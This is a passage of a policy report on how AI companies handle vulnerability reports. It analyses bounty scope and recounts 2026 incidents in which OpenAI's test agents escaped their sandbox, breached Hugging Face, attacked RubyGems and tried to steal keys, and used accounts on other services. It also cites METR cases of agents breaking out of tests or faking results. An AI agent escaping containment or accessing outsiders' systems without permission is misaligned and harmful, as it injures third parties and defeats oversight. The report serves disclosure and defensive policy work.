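Among companies that exclude AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven cited expected model behaviour, five cited results that finders could not reproduce, four cited low risk and two cited the impossibility of a direct fix. Lack of impact is a fair reason to reject a report of a rude poem, but poor reproducibility and expected behaviour are bad reasons to reject a report of prompt injection, because an attack that is unreliable or already known can still empty a user's mailbox.

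Reward levels suggest that most companies with bounty programmes treat AI flaws as ordinary vulnerabilities. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst traditional vulnerabilities.

Piao and colleagues classify 46 companies as "proactive", 115 as "silent" and 103 as "restrictive". The last label is misleading, because 96 of the 103 have no channel for any kind of vulnerability and only seven refuse reports about AI. A company that never wrote a policy is easier to help than one that considered AI reports and rejected them, and it can start by providing an email address for reports.

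The "proactive" group is also mixed. Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage AI reports, while 29 only add AI to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Google's dedicated AI programme both opened after the study ended, so its findings on the largest companies are already out of date. Its findings on small companies may be more current, since the companies that provide models changed their policies most often.

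### Whether the policies match the harm

The study also compares the policies with AI security papers from four conferences (260 according to the abstract, 359 according to the main text) and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

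Part of this gap comes from which incidents the database records. Newspapers are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quiet data theft, and a vulnerability that a company fixes privately may never appear in the database. The true share of content problems could therefore be well below 41%, but it would have to be very low before it seemed adequate that one company in 20 accepts such reports.

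The study recommends that companies set up a dedicated channel for safety problems and record how common those problems are, with data that outside researchers can study. It does not ask them to cover every biased or false answer in a bounty program. The email company's separate safety route would meet most of these recommendations at little cost, provided someone counts the reports as well as answering them.

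Policies have also tended to lag behind research and incidents. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of all mentions of AI in the policies, but for less than half of the incidents and papers. The gap was shorter for prompt injection. The study dates one company's acceptance of prompt injection reports to 2020, which is doubtful because the term came into use only in 2022. Companies may also have accepted AI reports under general wording long before their policies mentioned AI, so the dates show only when they made their position clear.

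One recommendation is that businesses that build on another firm's model should either forward relevant reports to that firm, or name the AI services they use and point finders to those services' policies. The email company already plans to forward reports, but it should also name its supplier so that a finder who gets no answer can report to the supplier instead.

### Earlier promises to governments

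Many of the leading AI companies had already promised to improve, in voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023. They accepted that weaknesses might remain in their systems even after thorough testing. They promised to reward people who reported such weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors", through bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI systems to their existing bounties. The UK government asked for clear and user-friendly ways to report "model vulnerabilities", a term that covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and bias.

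By February 2024 few of the companies had made much progress. In a test that read the companies' procedures and sent reports through them, a company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and answering messages. Google and Nvidia got full marks. The companies did much better on ordinary cyber security than on flaws in models, and those that had combined the two procedures scored higher, which is some support for a single intake form. Every company's press office could be reached through a simple email address that took minutes to find, so setting up a working contact was evidently not the main difficulty.

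Whether the companies keep the American promise today depends on how strictly one reads it. Most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, even though jailbreaks are meant to make a model behave unsafely. But the promise allowed contests and prizes as alternatives, so the invitation-only programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic probably satisfy its wording. They serve its purpose less well, because someone who finds a jailbreak by accident won't have applied to join.

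### The attack on Hugging Face

All these policies and promises assume that an outsider finds a flaw in the company's system. That assumption did not hold in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working inside a closed test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had found an intrusion into its own systems, not a flaw in an OpenAI product, and did not know who was responsible.

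The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack and that the company could not tell which model the system used. Hugging Face had already notified law enforcement.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on their own network. They began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack on 21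 July.

Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the breach began, and only about one of those days came after the decisive alert. OpenAI was slow to find out, but once it knew, it told Hugging Face and the public about as quickly as could reasonably be expected.

Press accounts differ on the details. Reuters reports, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (published in The Straits Times), that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated about the attack around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. This fits OpenAI's account if Reuters's sources left out the customer enquiry of 17 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were.

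OpenAI had chances to act before the breach. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a further alert on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders in charge did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

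Each team had only part of the evidence, as happens when safety and security reports go to separate inboxes. A shared queue would help only if staff also entered what they noticed themselves. An engineer who sees an agent behave oddly during a test is as good a source as an outside researcher, and should have to fill in the same short form.

OpenAI handled an ordinary software flaw much faster. While investigating the incident of 5 July, its staff learned that the agents had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in a product made by the software firm JFrog. They reported it to JFrog on 6 July. A later vulnerability in the same product received a CVE identifier. There was a well-known procedure for reporting a software flaw to its vendor, but no comparable routine for telling an unrelated organization that an AI agent had been inside its systems.

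### Cases that outsiders uncovered

In other cases OpenAI did not discover the problem itself. On 11 May hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a public store of code for the programming language Ruby. A member of the RubyGems security team announced the attack the next day, and the service stopped accepting new accounts for several days. Nobody publicly named a culprit until 11 September, 123 days after the packages appeared, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) used public evidence to trace them to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*.

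OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the company described their tasks as benign and the information they collected as public. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had also tried to steal users' keys, but could not tell whether the attempts had succeeded. OpenAI holds records that could help determine whether they did, which is one reason a company in its position owes the affected party more than a press statement.

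Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the breach at Hugging Face gave it reason to look, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters an account that supports the first explanation. They said OpenAI's staff realised their agents were responsible only after the outside researchers had found the attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*).

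The delay also mattered because the agents had tried to exploit a vulnerability in RubyGems that nobody else was known to have found. RubyGems patched it more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently. A warning in May would have let RubyGems patch it sooner, whoever was to blame for the attack.

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site in an earlier episode that began on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. Researchers told Reuters that the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI's August report described, but they found no evidence that it led to a breach.

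The table sets out the dates for each case.

| Affected party | Activity began | OpenAI recognised its part | OpenAI told the affected party | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, main breach | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Hugging Face, earlier activity | 13 May | By 26 August, at least in part | By September, for the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged | Partly on 26 August, more in September |
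| RubyGems | 11 May | September, according to Reuters' sources | Not before 11 September, as far as the researchers could learn | Attack on 12 May, OpenAI's part on 11 September |
| Four other online services | July | By 28 July | Notices under way on 28 July | 28 July, without the services' names |

The last row comes from an update in which OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used one account on each of four other services during the attack on Hugging Face, and a few more during other tests. It promised to contact the services' owners directly. Notifying owners privately and publishing only a count is reasonable, since a small service may not want the attention, but it means outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI notified every owner.

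The list is probably incomplete. The researchers behind the RubyGems report had also helped trace activity on a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents there were its own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in early September Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in which its agents had accessed other people's systems without authorisation. Another case began at Irregular, a firm testing an OpenAI model. OpenAI says that a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, that the affected third parties have since been notified, and that Irregular has reported related incidents involving other AI companies.

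In the Irregular case, the developer built the model, the tester ran it, and a third party's website was harmed. Unless the contract between developer and tester specifies who must warn the third party, each may assume the other has done so. Software companies face the same difficulty with their suppliers.

Much of the evidence about these dates comes from OpenAI itself. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack for the evaluation group METR. They set out to understand how the agents had behaved, not how promptly the company warned people. METR has since called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's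 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has also documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, though not all of these involved an outsider's systems.

### What a disclosure policy offers an outsider harmed by AI

Suppose the email assistant misreads a customer's request and sends 500 booking enquiries to a small hotel in one night. An ordinary disclosure policy offers the hotel's owner very little, because the owner has never heard of the email company, has no account and has found no vulnerability.

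| Part of the policy | What it does for a researcher | What it does for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Gives an address for reports | The same, and this is the most useful part, if someone reads messages at night |
| Scope | Lists the products and flaws that count | Probably nothing, because the damage is to the hotel's systems |
| Safe harbour | Protects people who test the product | Almost nothing, because the hotel did no testing |
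| Response times | Promises an answer within days | Too slow while messages are still arriving |
| Publication terms | Set a date for publishing the flaw | They should not apply, since the hotel may have to warn its own guests |
| Reward | May pay for a valid report | Nothing, and any compensation is a matter for lawyers |

Internet providers solved part of this problem long ago. They publish an address for complaints about abuse, and anyone who receives spam or an attack from their network can use it without being a customer. AI companies whose agents act on the internet need something similar. The email company can add a short paragraph to its policy:

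> If our assistant has sent you messages you did not want, shown you someone else's mail or used your systems without permission, please tell us, even if you are not a customer. You do not need to know how it happened. Someone will reply within four hours, day or night. You are free to tell anyone you like.

The person affected first has to work out whom to contact, which may be the hardest part. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The assistant's messages should therefore identify the company that runs it and give an address for complaints. That won't help if an attacker has removed that information or an agent has escaped from a test, so the company should also be able to search its logs when someone outside the company supplies a time, an internet address or a credential. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out whose agent it was by comparing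 details like these.

Victims can help other companies check their own records by publishing the addresses and account names used in an attack early. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described the attack in general terms and left these details out. Victims have good reasons to withhold them, since an attacker may read the notice too. They could instead share the details privately with the main AI companies and ask each one to check. OpenAI was already in contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, and such a list might have saved OpenAI three days.

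A company should warn the people affected without waiting for them to complain. AI companies' published outbound policies would have given OpenAI reason to tell RubyGems about the vulnerability in its code, but not that OpenAI's own agents had tried to exploit it. The email company should separately commit to warning anyone whose systems its assistant has probably entered or misused, within 24 hours of reaching that conclusion. The warning should give the times, the accounts and addresses involved, any data the assistant saw or changed, the passwords or keys to replace, and a person to call. The company should send it even if it doesn't yet know why the assistant acted as it did, because the recipient can change a password without that explanation.

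After one such case, staff should search their older logs for others. OpenAI's review found several accounts on other services but missed RubyGems, which outsiders identified from public files. The email company could search its year-long list of the assistant's actions for similar cases.

OpenAI plans to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides on matters such as stopping a test or notifying affected parties "where appropriate". These are sensible responses to the failures of May and June, but the published plan sets no deadline for notifying affected parties, and "where appropriate" lets the company judge when to do so. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting misalignment incidents, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. Some safety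 researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough.

The laws that set deadlines for reporting AI incidents mostly require reports to go to public authorities, so a small firm harmed by an incident can't count on hearing about it that way.

An affected company may also need technical help that only AI developers can give. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work only after the two had made contact. Developers could offer this kind of emergency access to any organisation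 investigating an attack by an AI agent, and explain in their disclosure policies how to request it. Until they do, the email company should choose a model it can run itself and test it on sample attack logs in advance.
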